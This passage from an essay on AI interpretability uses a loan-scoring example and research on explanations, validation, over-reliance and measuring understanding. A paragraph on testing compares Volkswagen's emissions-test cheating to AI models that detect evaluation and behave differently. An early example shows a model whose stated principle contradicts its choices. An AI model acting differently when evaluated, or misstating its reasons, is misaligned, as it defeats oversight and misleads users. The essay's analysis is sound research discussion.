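For example, a rise from 80% to 85% closes a quarter of the gap to 100%. The 18 models' explanations closed between 11% and 37% of the gap.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, although anyone who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue straight.

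The form of an explanation also matters. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared several forms of explanation for three small models that answered questions about a passage.

| Explanation | Change in the predictor's accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| The model's step-by-step reasoning | +18.4 to +24.0 |
| The most influential sentence in the passage | +9.9 to +16.9 |
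| A justification written after the answer | +2.8 to +4.5 |
| The most influential evidence, rewritten fluently by a language model | +1.7 to +2.4 |
| The most influential word or phrase | −1.1 to +0.6 |

Much of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning came from the information it contained about the passage. Reasoning from Llama 3 raised accuracy by 24.0 points for Llama's own answers and by an average of 18.2 points for the other models' answers, so about three-quarters of the gain did not depend on information specific to Llama.

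Developers can train models to give reasoning that better predicts their answers, but the improvement has been narrow. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded a model for reasoning that let a second model predict its answers. On questions with a planted cue, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X", the second model's score for detecting the cue's influence rose by 35 points. On questions altered in more general ways, accuracy rose by only 2 points. The improvement also didn't extend to cues against an answer.

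### When the same input can produce different outputs

The loan formula always gives the same applicant the same score. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse an application in one run and approve the same one in the next. A person then needs to understand the distribution of outcomes, meaning how often the system produces each one.

Suppose a lender uses such a model and it approves our applicant in 20% of runs. The applicant reduces their debt, applies again and gets the loan. Even if the debt made no difference at all, a refusal followed by an approval would occur 16% of the time (0.8 × 0.2). To learn whether the debt mattered, the lender has to run both versions many times and compare the rates. A useful counterfactual would be the nearest change that raises the chance of approval to, say, 90%:

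minimise *d*(*x*, *x*′) subject to P(approve | *x*′) ≥ 0.9

Some contrastive questions have no answer. If two applicants submit identical files and the lender approves only one by random draw, no fact about either applicant explains the difference. The lender can explain why people with such files have a 20% chance of approval, but most applicants would probably object to the draw itself.

*Would this change your answer?* measures how changes to a prompt affect a model's behaviour. In one example, Gemma-3-27B described a short piece of code that produces random numbers, and misstated their range in 26 of 30 responses. The code named two values "max" and "min", although its results could be higher than "max". After the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses. They counted a change to the prompt as effective if it moved the rate of a behaviour by at least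 50 percentage points, and ineffective if it moved the rate by 15 or less.

They then tested whether three tools that read a model's internal activity could help an AI system predict which changes would be effective. With any of the tools, the system predicted no better than it did from reading the conversation alone. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. One tool's outputs explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the effective changes. The researchers had also filtered out behaviour that shifted for no apparent reason, such as a character's name changing from Sarah to Anna after a trivial edit. Such shifts are common in ordinary use and may not be predictable at all.

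The wording of an input also affects the output. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests of faithfulness, many of which alter the input, don't suit models' explanations of themselves. It cites evidence that adding "Please answer this question" to a prompt can make a model less accurate. So when a researcher changes a fact in the input and the answer changes, the cause may be the new phrasing rather than the new fact.

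Because a model's predictions can depend on how a question is worded, it is worth testing several wordings, but anticipating its behavior is still possible. When Mayne and colleagues tried 50 versions of their income question on Llama 3.3 70B, its predictions were stable except for people close to the cut-off. Of the changes that had originally failed to reverse a prediction, 91.4% failed under all 50 versions. The answer depends most on wording for applicants near the cut-off, who have the most reason to ask what a small change would do.

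Even someone who understands a system well cannot predict the exact text of an open-ended output. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore ask whether an explanation narrows down the possible outputs, in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*. Given the explanation that a model's news summaries include the key event, a reader can expect a summary of an article about the opening of the Paris Olympics to mention the ceremony.

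The researchers broke GPT-4 Turbo's explanations into separate points and checked how many of the expected points appeared in its outputs for new inputs. For news summaries, 81% to 89% did, depending on how they asked for the explanation. For medical suggestions, only 51% to 59% did. A patient who used the model's explanation to predict its recommendations for a relative with the same symptoms would have been wrong about nearly half of them.

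## Judging whether a system serves its purpose

Under the workshop's definition, stakeholders should also understand whether a system serves its purpose, which is the definition's most demanding requirement. Someone who can predict every decision a loan score will produce may still not know whether the lender should use it. The score's objective, the reasons for a refusal and the effect of a lower debt are all facts about the system and how its makers built it, but judging whether the score serves its purpose also requires knowing whether people repay five-year loans. A stakeholder therefore needs evidence of how the system has performed, and needs to understand enough about how it works to judge whether that evidence will hold for the next applicant.

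Broniatowski gives the example of software meant to sort job applicants' CVs by merit. If it makes many mistakes, or sorts people by age or race, it is a poor classifier because it doesn't do what the employer wanted. An engineer could correctly describe every step of its calculation without noticing either fault.

### Verification and validation

Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, while validation, as NIST uses the word, means checking that it suits a specific intended use.

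The lender can verify its formula in an afternoon. The specification is one line of arithmetic and a cut-off, so a tester can enter a few invented applicants and check the results by hand. Suppose a programmer wrote "more than 40" where the specification has "40 or more". An applicant with an income of 30, a debt of 12 and 16 months of credit history would score exactly 40, and the system would wrongly refuse the loan. The tester would catch this error without knowing anything about which applicants repay.

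Validation takes much longer. Suppose the lender approved 1,000 people five years ago and has followed them since.

| Score | Borrowers | Paid on time in the first year | Repaid in full over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 59 | 500 | 465 (93%) | 385 (77%) |
| 60 or more | 500 | 495 (99%) | 395 (79%) |

The score met its objective, because borrowers with lower scores were seven times as likely to miss a payment in the first year. But over five years, 23% of the lower group and 21% of the higher group failed to repay in full, so the score hardly distinguished good loans from bad ones. The system passes verification but fails validation if the lender wants to identify people who will repay.

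An applicant could understand this table in a minute if the lender published it, but to judge the system they would also need to know how many bad loans the lender can afford and whether the people it turned away would have repaid. Some applicants who scored 30 might have repaid in full, but the lender can't find out without lending to a few of them. NIST advises organisations to measure accuracy on data that represent the conditions of expected use, and a record of approved borrowers does not represent everyone who applies.

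### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, researchers compared several ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks did best, according to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). On one set of records, they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which is based on a weighted sum much like the loan formula. AUC is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen patient who died as riskier than a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers still decided that the neural networks were too risky to use on patients.

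They had noticed the danger because a less accurate method produced readable rules, including the one mentioned earlier, that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors on the project thought this was probably a true pattern in the data, according to AAAS's talk summary *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. Intensive care had lowered the death rate of patients with asthma, and a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withdrawn that care.

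The researchers knew several ways to remove the asthma problem from the neural networks, but they abandoned the networks because they couldn't tell what else was wrong. Pregnant women with pneumonia may also have received aggressive treatment, for example, in which case a network might have recommended sending them home too. Logistic regression had picked up the asthma pattern as well, but anyone could see its weight and change it.

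A purely statistical test would have missed the danger of the rule. Researchers usually test a model on records they kept back from training, and most asthmatic patients in those records would also have gone to intensive care. These patients survived more often, so the rule counted as correct. A separate test on asthmatic patients alone would probably have found the model accurate for the same reason, and repairing the rule would probably have made the model look slightly less accurate. To expose the danger, the researchers would have needed records of asthmatic patients who didn't get intensive care. Such records were scarce, and withholding care to collect them is usually unethical.

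Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a generalised additive model that also included some pairs of inputs. They used 46 facts about each of 14,199 patients. The model's AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees, like the lender's) and 0.843 for logistic regression, so on these records the readable model was no less accurate. It learned the asthma rule again, and it also rated patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain as safer, a problem nobody had recognised in the original study. The chart for heart rate was oddly flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute, which led the researchers to discover that the data contained no heart rates in that range. Whoever compiled the records had apparently entered every normal heart rate as zero.

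Reading a model this way raises suspicions that someone still has to check. Caruana and colleagues suspect that lung disease and chest pain resemble asthma, but call for further investigation. They also warn that the model's charts show correlations and could change if someone added or removed an input. People are most likely to notice a rule that contradicts what they already know, so they could easily miss a false rule that sounds sensible.

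Whether the asthma rule is a mistake depends on the model's purpose. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) describes the original model as good for health insurers but in need of repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die given the care they normally receive, and asthmatic patients normally receive a lot of it. The weights and the AUC are the same for both users, so studying the model alone cannot show whether it serves its purpose.

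### Clear models and missed mistakes

The people on the pneumonia project were looking for faults and knew a lot about medicine. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested whether ordinary people also catch mistakes more easily when they can see how a model works. In four experiments, 3,800 online participants estimated the prices of flats with a model's help.

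The first experiment divided 1,250 participants into five groups. Four groups saw a model with either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and with its weights either visible or hidden. The fifth group had no model. The researchers built the two models to predict the same price for each ordinary flat, so only the presentation differed. For each flat, participants with a model guessed what it would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own price. The table gives the average results for ten ordinary New York flats, which had a mean price of about $1.2 million.

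| What participants saw | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Gap between their own price and the model's | Gap between their own price and the real one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, weights visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight inputs, weights visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two inputs, weights hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight inputs, weights hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
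| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

People who saw two weights were by far the best at predicting the model's output, so their model had the greatest simulatability. People who saw all eight weights were the worst, although they had the most information. But the people who saw two weights didn't follow their model's predictions significantly more closely than people who saw the eight-input model with hidden weights. All four groups would have been more accurate if they had copied the model's predictions.

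The researchers then showed participants flats that the models badly mispriced. Both models added $350,000 for every bathroom, so they greatly overpriced a 726-square-foot flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the weights stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't (p = 0.003), although the researchers had expected them to notice the error. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical US levels, gave the same result.

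In a third experiment, with 1,000 people, participants priced every flat themselves before they saw the model, and visible weights no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had distracted people from the flat itself. In a fourth experiment, with 800 people, they warned half the participants that certain flats were unusual. These are the average prices people gave.

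| Flat | No warning, weights visible | No warning, weights hidden | Warning, weights visible | Warning, weights hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three bathrooms, 726 square feet | $1.43 million | $1.32 million | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |
| Three bathrooms, 350 square feet | $1.03 million | $0.92 million | $0.89 million | $0.84 million |

When people got no warning, seeing the model's weights moved their price estimates about $110,000 further towards the model's mistake. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they were warned.

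The experiments were large, and the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, so the result is worth taking seriously. But the participants were amateurs who received a fixed fee and lost nothing by giving an implausible price, and the result rests on a handful of unusual flats. It also doesn't show that visible weights are useless for finding faults, since the researchers used the weights to work out which flats the models would overprice. Seeing the weights may help someone search for faults in advance but distract them when they are working through a pile of cases.

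A loan officer is usually in the second position. The earlier applicant had no income but scored exactly 40. The sum is correct, and an officer who has just checked it may be less likely to wonder how someone without an income will make the payments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest flagging unusual cases, asking people for their own judgement first, and hiding a model's internals until the user requests them. They present these as ideas for further tests, though their third and fourth experiments already give some support to the first two.

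### Irrelevant cues and over-reliance

A system can also do well in tests by relying on something irrelevant, as the husky classifier relied on snow. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, deliberately trained that classifier badly. They then showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. At first, 10 of the students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing which parts of each image had most influenced the predictions, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

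This is encouraging, but snow is easy to see and the students knew enough to be suspicious of it. *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested three types of explanation on models trained to rely on irrelevant signals. They were ineffective when the user did not already know what to look for, especially if the signal was hard to see, such as a slight blur in the background. Some explanations also pointed to irrelevant signals in models that did not use them.

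*On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (Holm, 2023) describes a related problem with heat maps of medical images. A map shows that part of a lung affected the model's output, but not which feature of it did. The doctor will probably assume that the model responded to whatever the doctor finds important there. If the model responded to a mark left by the scanner instead, the map would still look like confirmation.

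An explanation can also lead people to accept a system's answers more often without helping them tell which are correct. When people accept answers they should have rejected, researchers call it over-reliance. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran an experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with the help of a language model (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 2025). Explanations made people rely more on both its correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. The contradictions helped because readers could find them without already knowing the answer.

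*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make teams of doctors and AI systems more accurate. This can happen even when the doctor relies too much on the system. Suppose a system is right 80% of the time, and a doctor working alone is right 60% of the time, whether or not the system is right. If the doctor follows the system in 70% of cases, chosen without regard to whether it is right, the team is right 74% of the time. If an explanation persuades the doctor to follow it in 90% of cases, the team is right 78% of the time. But the doctor is no better at judging when the system is wrong, and now accepts its wrong answers in 18% of all cases, up from 14%.

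### The argument that testing is enough

If explanations are so unreliable as a guide to performance, perhaps people should measure performance and leave it at that. The argument runs as follows:

1. People want to understand a system for the sake of something else, above all reliable decisions.
2. They can test reliability directly, without understanding the system.
3. If they can test for what they want, they don't need a roundabout way of getting it.
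4. So interpretability is dispensable.

The philosopher Maya Krishnan (2020) argues in *Against Interpretability* that interpretability is often a means to a further end, such as justification or non-discrimination, and that people mistake this one possible solution for the problem itself. For example, a lender worried that its ensemble of decision trees discriminates can compare the ensemble's decisions across groups of applicants without knowing why any tree voted as it did. However, Pedeferri's (2021) summary of the paper reports that Krishnan does not claim to have made "a decisive case for the abandonment of the concepts".

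Support for direct testing comes mostly from medicine. Under what Holm calls the Validation View, a doctor is justified in using a black-box system's output if the system has passed the tests that regulators apply to drugs and devices. Doctors already prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because randomised trials have shown that they work. Aspirin relieved pain for most of a century before anyone knew how. Convincing explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long removed far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer, on the theory that this would stop the disease returning. Trials eventually showed that smaller operations worked as well.

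People can want to understand a system for reasons other than reliability. Holm borrows an example in which a validated system recommends that a patient with breast cancer have both breasts removed. The patient has to weigh that recommendation against what matters in her life, and her doctor can't help much without knowing why the system ranks this treatment above the others. Holm concludes that validation isn't enough when doctor and patient decide together, but allows that it may be enough elsewhere. The example is persuasive, although medical knowledge about the treatments could provide some of what the patient needs. It also bears more on the reasons for a decision than on whether the system works.

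The claim that people can test reliability directly matters more for the purpose clause, because the rest of the argument fails without it.

### When tests are missing or misleading

Some tests come too late or can't be run at all. The lender has to wait five years to find out whether this year's loans were good, and the pneumonia researchers could not send asthmatic patients home to see whether they died. In both cases, someone who understands the system can find reasons to doubt it without those results. Duede, a philosopher of science, notes that opacity doesn't affect what we can know when people can verify the outputs independently, as when an astronomer looks at a picture to see whether the software has found a galaxy. But when scientists treat a system's outputs as claims about the world that they can't check one by one, it is reasonable to ask what justifies their belief that the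 system is reliable.

Conditions can also change after the test. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* gives the example of credit scores that count a person's debt ratio, which borrowers can improve by requesting higher credit limits without changing their spending. The lender's formula has a similar weakness. If the refused applicant had opened a credit card three years ago and never used it, the score would be 60 − 36 + 36 = 60, and the lender would approve the loan. The formula gives weight to months of credit history because earlier borrowers spent those months repaying debts. Someone who knows this can predict that the score will become less reliable once people learn to build up credit history without borrowing. A test on old records can't reveal this problem, because the earlier borrowers had no reason to do that.

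Continued testing works well where mistakes show up quickly and do little harm. The users of a spam filter will notice within a day if it starts to delete their email, but a lender that relies on five-year outcomes could make thousands of bad loans before it detects a problem. The lender also needs to monitor repayments however well its staff understand the scoring formula, because that understanding doesn't let them foresee a recession.

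Tests are least informative when a system behaves differently during them. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and cut pollution while they lasted, so the cars passed but polluted far more on the road. Large AI models that can detect when they are being evaluated raise the same concern. A better test can reveal such behaviour without anyone looking inside the system. Researchers exposed the Volkswagen software by measuring emissions from cars in ordinary traffic. Tools that examine the internals of language models are still too unreliable to show on their own whether a model behaves differently when evaluated.

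Understanding and testing also help each other. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, points out that opacity makes it difficult to evaluate a system's accuracy and fairness. Yoon et al. (2021) describe investigators who got round an algorithm's opacity with large, detailed data sets and some creativity, and observe that seeing its reasoning would have made the investigators' work appreciably easier. Knowing the algorithm's target also helped the researchers who studied the health-care cost algorithm. According to NIST, a transparent system is not necessarily accurate or fair, but it is difficult to determine whether an opaque one is, especially over time.

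So the argument succeeds for some systems and fails for others. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote offers a sensible test for medicine, where opacity is a problem insofar as it stops a model from working on new patients or worsens the decisions doctors make with it. A 2025 review, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, finds a compelling case against autonomous black boxes but not against every medical system that lacks explanations. Opacity is a problem for the lender's ensemble because its mistakes take years to appear, and the people it decides about can be harmed in the meantime.

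Krishnan also argues against a narrower idea of interpretability than the workshop's, the demand that people understand how an algorithm categorises things. The workshop wanted people to understand both that and whether the algorithm works, and a well-run trial with clear results is one of the best ways to show them whether it works. A patient who has read that a validated system found 95 of 100 tumours, and raised 10 false alarms among 100 healthy people, understands something important about the system even if how it works is completely opaque.

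### Whether the clause belongs in the definition

Under the purpose clause, a bad system still counts as interpretable if people can see its failings. Suppose one lender has a score that works very well but keeps all repayment figures secret. Another publishes a table like the one above, from which any applicant can see that its score is nearly useless for five-year loans. The second lender's system is more interpretable under this clause, although the first lender's is better.

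The purpose also does not have to be a good one. A lender could build a score to find people who will pay late every month and run up fees without defaulting. An applicant who learns this, and sees from the figures that the score finds such people reliably, understands whether the system serves its purpose and has good reason to borrow elsewhere.

A more serious difficulty is that the clause makes interpretability depend on things outside the system. On the day the lender introduces its formula, no five-year record exists, so even its best analyst can't know whether the score serves its purpose. If the lender later deletes its repayment records, the formula becomes less interpretable even though its weights haven't changed. This is very odd if interpretability is a feature of a model's form, but less odd if it is a relation between a system and a person, since what a person can understand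 always depends on the evidence they can get. An applicant who knows that nobody has yet tested the score over five years also understands more than one who assumes that somebody has.

Removing the clause and leaving the matter to validation, as NIST does, would make interpretability easier to measure and give each job to people with the right skills. But an organisation can validate a system thoroughly without telling anyone outside it. The rest of the definition would also be too easy to satisfy. A doctor who knew that the pneumonia model predicted deaths, could explain any patient's score and could work out the next one by hand would count as understanding it completely, but might still send a patient with asthma home.

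## Understanding in time, and how understanding is measured

A correct explanation is of little use if it comes too late. Suppose the seller sells the house to somebody else on Thursday, and the refused applicant learns on Friday that paying off 4,000 euros would have been enough. The workshop's definition requires understanding "in a timely manner", so the system was not interpretable to this applicant when it mattered.

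The date of the letter does not settle whether an explanation is in time. Write *g* for the time the lender takes to give the information, *u* for the time the applicant takes to understand it, *a* for the time they need to act on it, and *D* for the time from the application to the deadline. The applicant understands in time if

*g* + *u* + *a* ≤ *D*

If the seller will hold the house for 45 days and the lender's letter comes on day 30, an applicant who understands it in a day and takes another 10 days to pay off the debt can reapply on day 41. That leaves the lender four days to decide again. If the letter had contained a page of statistics that took a week to understand, the applicant would have missed the deadline.

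Legal limits mostly apply to *g*, perhaps because a regulator can easily check the date on a letter. A lender can meet the limit with a letter that the applicant won't understand until the house is no longer available.

### Limits for pilots, loan officers, applicants and auditors

Pilots can have only a few seconds to respond to TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on airliners. It first warns of nearby aircraft and then, if a collision threatens, issues an instruction such as to climb or descend. Guidance from the airlines' association IATA and Europe's air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2022), gives pilots 5 seconds to respond to the first instruction and 2.5 seconds for later ones. A late response can make the instruction useless. Under the UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory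 (RA)*, pilots must follow the instruction immediately, even if air traffic control has told them to do something else, unless following it would endanger the aircraft.

No one can work out in five seconds why the system chose "climb", so pilots have to learn beforehand how it works, including that it takes no account of instructions from air traffic control. After landing, they can find out why it gave a particular instruction. However, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) found from radar recordings of core European airspace that pilots often did not fly the system's instructions correctly. IATA and EUROCONTROL say that correct responses depend on how effective the training was.

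A loan officer with a customer at the desk has a few minutes, though no credit rule sets that limit. Lenders in the United States have 30 days to announce a decision, which may give an officer who suspects a data-entry mistake some time to investigate before the decision letter goes out.

An American applicant who is refused a loan may wait much longer for reasons. If the lender's first letter mentions only the right to request them, the rule reproduced in *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, from the US consumer finance regulator, the CFPB, gives the applicant 60 days to ask and the lender 30 days to reply. The reasons could therefore arrive 60 days after the application if the applicant asks at once, or 120 days after it if the applicant asks on the last day. A lender that offers a different loan instead does not have to keep the offer open for any set period, so it might lapse before the applicant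 knows why the lender rejected the original request.

The GDPR's usual limit of one month can also be extended. Ireland's Data Protection Commission explains in *How long will it take?* that an organisation must act "without undue delay" but can take two further months if the request is complex or it has received many requests. It must give its reasons for the delay within the first month. According to the Commission's *How long does an organisation have to respond to my access request?*, it doesn't need anyone's permission to extend the limit. An applicant whom a system refused in less than a second could therefore wait three months for an explanation.

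An auditor can often spend months studying a system, but the time is still limited. Federal Register's *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011) records that Congress extended the time limit for civil actions under US credit law from two years to five. A lender also needs five years to see whether a five-year loan is fully repaid, so an auditor who waits for complete repayment records before investigating a suspicious refusal may finish after the applicant has lost the right to sue.

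### A simple measure of understanding within a time limit

As an illustration, suppose a researcher gives a stakeholder *s* a fixed set of questions about a system and counts the correct answers within a time *T*:

*I*(*s*, *T*) = correct answers within *T* / number of questions

In an invented example, the lender's staff answer 20 questions about each model: 6 on the reasons for particular decisions, 6 on altered applications, 2 on the objective and 6 on whether borrowers repay. The formula is old, and the lender has lost all record of what its analysts fitted it to and who repaid. The 500 trees are new and come with a program for testing altered applications and a file that states the training target and the repayment results. The staff could therefore answer more questions about the trees than about the formula, which would reverse the two models' ranking.

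| Stakeholder and model | 10 minutes | One day | Four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan officer, formula | 12 (60%) | 12 (60%) | 12 (60%) |
| Loan officer, trees | 2 (10%) | 8 (40%) | 14 (70%) |
| Auditor, formula | 12 (60%) | 12 (60%) | 12 (60%) |
| Auditor, trees | 4 (20%) | 16 (80%) | 19 (95%) |

Both people can quickly answer any question about the formula that needs only arithmetic. Extra time doesn't help, because the answers to the other questions no longer exist. The trees take much longer to investigate but are better documented. The auditor understands the trees better than the formula within a day, while the officer needs more than a day. Since the officer has only ten minutes with a customer, the formula is more interpretable for the officer, and the trees are more interpretable for the auditor.

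Whoever chooses the questions strongly influences the result. If the researcher dropped the 8 questions about the objective and repayment, both people would score 100% with the formula, so they could never score higher with the trees. Lucky guesses would also raise the scores, so the researcher should first test people without any explanation, as Hase and Bansal did.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) uses a similar measure, the share of 20 test cases in which a participant correctly predicts an AI system's decision from an explanation. The researchers hid the decision so that participants could not copy it. The paper treats prediction as only one of several abilities that show understanding. When asked what they had learned, some participants described the coloured map in the explanation but no feature of the data beneath it.

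### Tests with real tasks, simple tasks and no people

*A Roadmap for a Rigorous Science of Interpretability* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts tests of interpretability into three levels by how close they come to real use. In an application-grounded test, the people who will use a system do their real work with it. The lender's officers might process applications with and without explanations while researchers count the data-entry mistakes the officers catch. In a human-grounded test, people do a simpler task, such as predicting the decisions for invented applicants. A functionally-grounded test involves no people, so researchers measure a proxy for understanding, such as the depth of a decision tree.

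The roadmap reports no experiments of its own. Its main advice is to connect the levels, because a measure such as tree depth is informative only if tests with people have shown that shallower trees are easier to use. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest building a large table of how well each method supports each real task, then looking for the factors that explain the results. One factor they propose is how much time the user has. A bedside decision needs a quick explanation, while someone investigating discrimination may be willing to spend hours on one.

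Tests of real work take a lot of time. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), participants used an AI system to mark brief disturbances in sleep recordings, and the study took about 5.5 hours per person. Explanations slowed the work, although participants sped up as they got used to them. One participant came to trust the system so much that they checked only the events it had flagged, so they would have missed any disturbance the system missed. A test in which people only predicted the system's outputs would not have revealed this habit.

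### A score for mental effort

Lalor and Guo (2022), in *Measuring algorithmic interpretability*, propose a score that a computer can calculate without testing anyone. They divide an algorithm into steps that a given group of people already knows how to do, estimate the mental effort of each step, and add up the results:

*CC* = Σ *e*^(*C*(*n*) + *P*(*n*) + 1)

For each step *n*, *C*(*n*) is the number of conditions the person must keep in mind and *P*(*n*) is the number of earlier steps that feed directly into it. A higher total means the algorithm is harder to understand. The exponential reflects the theory that each additional thing to keep in mind adds more difficulty than the one before.

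In the first example, a shop calculates its revenue by multiplying each item's price by the quantity sold and adding the results. For someone who knows multiplication and addition, the calculation's score is *e* + *e*², or about 10.1. The score drops to *e*, or about 2.7, for someone who has learned to treat the whole calculation as a single operation, called a dot product. If the shop counts only items that cost more than $10, the extra condition raises the scores to about 27.5 and 7.4.

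Lalor and Guo also scored two algorithms that recommend films. The first, which adjusts an average rating for the film and the user, scored 172 for people with either low or high expertise. The second, which finds users with similar tastes, scored 360 for people with low expertise and 259 for those with high expertise. Lalor and Guo suggest that regulators could set a maximum score for loan algorithms, based on what people with a high-school education know.

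Such a limit would be premature. The scores follow from a theory of mental effort, and Lalor and Guo did not test whether people find an algorithm scoring 360 harder to understand than one scoring 172. They also allow that another function could replace the exponential, which would change every score. The scores also ignore repetition, because people grasp "do this for every item" as one idea. If the trees count as items in a list, "ask every tree and take the majority" would get the same score for 500 trees as for 5. That may be right for the general procedure, but a refused applicant wants to know why most of the trees voted against them.

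### Testing what people can do with an explanation

In *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2023) borrowed a test of understanding from education research. By this test, people who understand something can explain it, interpret it, apply it, put it in perspective, empathise with others' views of it and reflect on their own beliefs. They interviewed 30 people about the Austrian employment algorithm. Ten received a written explanation, ten discussed it with a researcher, and ten clicked through an interactive version.

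Participants then estimated job-seekers' chances of finding work, explained how the algorithm would handle a new case, and worked out why it had classified two similar people differently. Nobody showed all six abilities, though several people combined up to four in one answer. Everyone could give at least a basic opinion on whether the algorithm was fair. One participant thought a classification fair because "I was of the same opinion", which shows no understanding of how the algorithm reached it.

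People who had only the written explanation ran into more difficulties than the 20 people in the other groups, only one of whom would have preferred text. Each group had only ten people, so these differences could partly reflect who was in them. The study also partly tested memory, because participants couldn't look at the explanation again during the tasks, whereas an applicant who receives a letter can reread it.

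The six abilities cover more than a prediction test does, and they help identify people who can repeat an explanation but cannot use it. They are less suitable for comparing systems. Schmude and colleagues found it hard to separate understanding of the algorithm from understanding of the employment service. Someone could show great empathy for job-seekers and still be wrong about how the algorithm scores them.

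### How long explanations take to use

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested which features of an explanation slow people down. Participants recommended meals or medicines to imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Each explanation was a list of rules, such as which foods an alien likes when it is rainy. The researchers recruited 900 people and analysed the answers of the 367 who passed the practice questions and never took more than five minutes on a question.

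New concepts slowed people down the most. People took about 6 seconds longer for each additional term that the rules defined and then used elsewhere, for a total increase of up to about 20 seconds. Longer explanations added about 10 seconds, and repeating the same conditions in several rules added at most a few. People answered 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a complicated condition each time than when the rules gave it a name, which was the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

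A lender that wanted to save applicants' time might therefore write "your debt is above 10,000 euros and your credit history is shorter than a year" instead of defining that combination as a "thin profile" and using the term later. This advice is tentative, because the researchers wrote the rules by hand and counted response times only for correct answers.

In most of the experiments, people took significantly longer to judge whether a changed input would affect a recommendation than to work out a recommendation themselves, and they made more mistakes. In the experiment on the length of medical explanations, the difference in time was 21 seconds. More complicated explanations did not clearly reduce accuracy, probably because the researchers had told participants to put accuracy first. People with a strict time limit might make more mistakes instead of taking longer.

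*Rules or Weights?* (2026) measured how quickly and accurately people predicted an AI system's output for data about mushrooms. With an explanation in view, people who checked one attribute after another against a threshold were right 74.6% of the time and took 9.2 seconds per answer, while those who estimated a weighted sum were right 64.6% of the time and took 11.0 seconds. The loan formula requires a weighted sum, so a short list of thresholds might serve a hurried officer better, if it matched the lender's decisions.

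The form of an explanation also affects how long people spend on a decision. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a decision, saw an AI system's suggestion and then decided again. Compared with no explanation, they spent 1.9 times as long on the second decision when the system highlighted the important features, 3.2 times with a bar chart and 4.0 times with text. They took about half as long when the system agreed with them. People may therefore give an explanation the least attention when they and the system have made the same mistake.

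### Decisions under time pressure

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) tested how people make decisions with an AI system's help when they have to hurry. In the larger of two experiments, 316 people used sets of rules to choose medicines for aliens, completing as many puzzles as they could in 20 minutes. Some saw the system's advice and a short explanation before they answered. Others answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answer. The system recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time.

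Half the conditions used timers, including one that counted down 60 seconds for each puzzle. Each cell in the table gives the average without timers, then with them. A second-best medicine earned half a point for accuracy. "Bad advice" means advice to use a wrong or second-best medicine.

| Help from the AI system | Seconds per puzzle | Accuracy | Bad advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86 → 44 | 66% → 51% | – |
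| Advice first | 76 → 41 | 77% → 74% | 41% → 59% |
| Own answer first | 79 → 55 | 79% → 76% | 36% → 44% |

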